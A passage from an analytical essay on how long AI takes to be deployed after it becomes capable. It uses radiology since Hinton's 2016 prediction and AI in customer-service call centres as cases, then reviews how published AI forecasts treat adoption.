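The number of active radiologists in the United States nevertheless grew by about 10% over the decade, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Works in Progress gives a lower figure of $520,000, up 48% since 2015, or roughly 9% after inflation. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Demand also rose because the population aged and more people had health insurance, so these figures don't show that AI created work for radiologists, only that other factors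 outweighed any work it removed. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners and are not the doctors Hinton was talking about.

A forecaster in 2016 could have estimated how much of a radiologist's job was at stake. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software had taken over all of that work and nothing else had changed, hospitals would have needed 64% as many radiologists. Imaging would have had to grow by 56% to keep them all busy (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). Americans' use of imaging had already risen 60% between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with digital systems that made reading faster. The 36% is probably too low for a radiologist who does no teaching or hands-on procedures,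 because the study also counted time spent on those.

### Which constraints held radiology back

Radiology software can help a radiologist or replace one, and the two uses faced different constraints. To sell software that helps, a company only has to show the FDA that it matches tools already on the market. Until about 2020, a shortage of approved products probably limited deployment most. After that, the main constraint was getting the products to work at each hospital. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from hospitals where it was not trained. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to reset the thresholds of Google's mammography system when they ran it at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients' care. By 2024, about 48% of radiologists used AI in some part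 of their practice.

A forecaster could have used an older technology to estimate how fast radiologists would adopt AI. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for it in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. If AI tools approved between 2018 and 2021 followed the same twelve-year path, radiologists would be using them on about three-quarters of suitable scans between 2030 and 2033. Adoption may take longer, since few AI tools earn a hospital extra money. A widely used tool may also fail to improve diagnosis. In one large study, clinics that adopted the older software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

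Replacing a radiologist with software is much harder. The FDA requires such software to reject any scan outside its competence. Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for people on low incomes, pay only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Officials and insurers want evidence from patients before they change these rules, so the time needed to gather that evidence adds to the time needed to change the rules. The ranges in this table are rough judgements made with hindsight, which makes it easy to choose flattering ones.

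| Step towards reading scans without a radiologist | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Software works reliably at hospitals new to it | 2 years | 5 years |
| Researchers test it on patients | 4 years | 6 years |
| Officials and insurers approve, pay for and cover it | 2 years | 6 years |
| Total | 8 years (2024) | 17 years (2033) |

A doctor who began the usual five years of American radiology training in 2016 would have finished in 2021, three years before the earliest date. If the programmes had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would have had about a thousand fewer new radiologists each year from 2021 on, so someone could have agreed with him about the software and still rejected the advice.

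The range for testing on patients is the easiest to check against a real case. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, began in 2021, and its full results came out in January 2026. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

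Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The trial covered about 106,000 women, and AI did not cause more false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had to follow women for two years after screening to count those cancers, and better software could not have shortened that wait.

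A 44% cut means about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200, so the software replaced most of the second readings and none of the first. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so the software would save them much less work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how Germany's screening programme put AI into routine use at some sites without waiting for the trial. The need for trial evidence therefore delays software that assists people less than software that replaces them.

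### A forecast for customer service

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that customer support jobs will be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Altman had better grounds for his forecast than Hinton did. A forum post, *where will call center workers go*, puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 when a person answers it and pennies when an AI agent does. No regulator has to approve a chatbot that tracks parcels, and most errors do little harm.

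The remaining constraints are mostly within each firm, which has to connect the AI agent to its records and decide what refunds it may give. Some firms have also deployed AI agents too early. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but the company began recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered.

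The most useful measure is the share of customer contacts that AI resolves without an employee. No public series tracks it, but employment gives a rough starting point. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide headcount at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such declines since the series began in 2009. If it would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, it is now about 10% below that path. If AI explains the whole gap, it resolves about a tenth of contacts.

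The table assumes that AI could resolve at most 80% of contacts and that firms keep people for disputes, fraud and distressed customers. It also assumes that contacts grow by 2% a year and that people spend as long on each remaining contact as they do now. The cloud and AI figures above give a slow case and a fast case for the speed of deployment.

| | Slow case (speed 0.15) | Fast case (speed 0.51) |
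|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts AI resolves at the end of 2030 | 17% | 47% |
| Date when AI resolves half of contacts | about 2043 | early 2031 |
| Call centre headcount at the end of 2030, compared with the 2023 peak | 5% lower | 39% lower |

The forecast is therefore that AI will resolve half of customer contacts sometime between 2031 and 2043. The earlier half of that range looks more likely, because a firm can try an AI agent on one type of question, whereas cloud migration often requires moving a whole computer system. Even in the fast case, most of today's call centre jobs would still exist in 2030. If headcount kept falling at its average pace since the peak, it would end 2030 about 14% below that peak, but the latest quarterly drop was the steepest so far.

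Employment in the Philippines seems to contradict this. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the country's contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. The figure comes from the industry's association, which has an interest in reporting growth, but that interest alone is unlikely to explain an increase of nearly 4%.

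Philippine growth and a worldwide decline can both be real if work is moving to the Philippines. Revelio Labs found that the decline started in high-income countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that better translation makes labour easier to trade across borders, so AI may be helping Philippine workers take jobs from people in richer countries. Cheaper service can also increase demand for it. If contacts grew by 5% a year instead of 2%, headcount in the slow case would end 2030 about 8% above the old peak.

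There are some early signs of change in the Philippines too. The industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million across all outsourced services. According to the Straits Times column, the cut is partly a correction of an overambitious plan. In *The Philippine Paradox*, Ammachchi (2026) reports that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows, as one would expect if AI were helping each worker handle more. American proposals to bring call centres home could also cut Philippine jobs, and a forecaster could mistake those losses for the effect of automation.

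The change in worldwide headcount between mid-2026 and mid-2027 will help to separate the cases, since headcount falls by about 4% in the fast case and hardly changes in the slow one. A fall in Philippine employment without new American restrictions would also favour the fast case. More firms rehiring, or laws that entitle callers to speak to a person, would favour the slow case and might lower the ceiling.

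### How published AI forecasts treat deployment

Most AI forecasting methods predict only when a capability will first exist, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. The review distinguishes that date from the dates when people use the capability widely and when it changes society. An engineer who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

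Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train a system comparable to a human brain, and put the median around 2050. It did not estimate how long firms would then take to use such a system. Forecasts that extend the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete have a further limit, because the usual measure counts a task as within reach when the system succeeds half the time. Few firms would hand over work at that error rate unless checking it cost very little.

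Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff", the speed-up that follows when AI helps to do AI research, comes closer to modelling use. He counts AI as readily able to do a task only if firms that made it a priority could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. This definition covers the cost of adoption, but it leaves out delays longer than a year, such as a five-year trial or an insurer's refusal, and assumes that firms do make adoption a priority.

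In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the 69-year gap doesn't measure an adoption lag, although Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. The gap mostly shows how much people's answers depend on whether the question mentions tasks or occupations.

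In a scenario, the lag between developing an AI capability and deploying it depends on who is assumed to use it. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the most important user of advanced AI is the company that built it, which uses the models to speed up its own research. That company doesn't need a customer, insurer or hospital to agree, so a very short lag is reasonable. Later, the scenario makes a bolder assumption, that governments afraid of falling behind a rival would quickly create special zones where AI systems can build up a robot economy without the usual red tape.

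Leopold Aschenbrenner and others argue that the lag will be short because they expect very capable systems to adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. This is plausible for software and data, and the rapid rewrite of Bun supports it. In radiology, such systems would have removed some of the delay at each hospital, but not the two years of waiting for cancers to appear or Medicare's rule about who reads the scan.

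Warnings about jobs often don't include a forecast of deployment. Dario Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That prediction depends on how fast employers adopt AI as well as on what the models can do. He has since said that AI may also expand some kinds of work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025) is a useful exception because it asked experts directly about use. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. This is close to the current trend, since the share would reach about 17% by mid-2030 at its recent rate of growth. Anyone can check the forecast against a published series.

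For some purposes, the right date to forecast is when a capability first appears. A labour ministry can wait to see how many firms adopt a system, but a security agency can't wait for widespread use of a model that can break into power grids, because the model is dangerous as soon as one hostile group has it. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on capability, and workforce policy on observed effects on jobs. A medical school that acted on capability alone would repeat Hinton's mistake.
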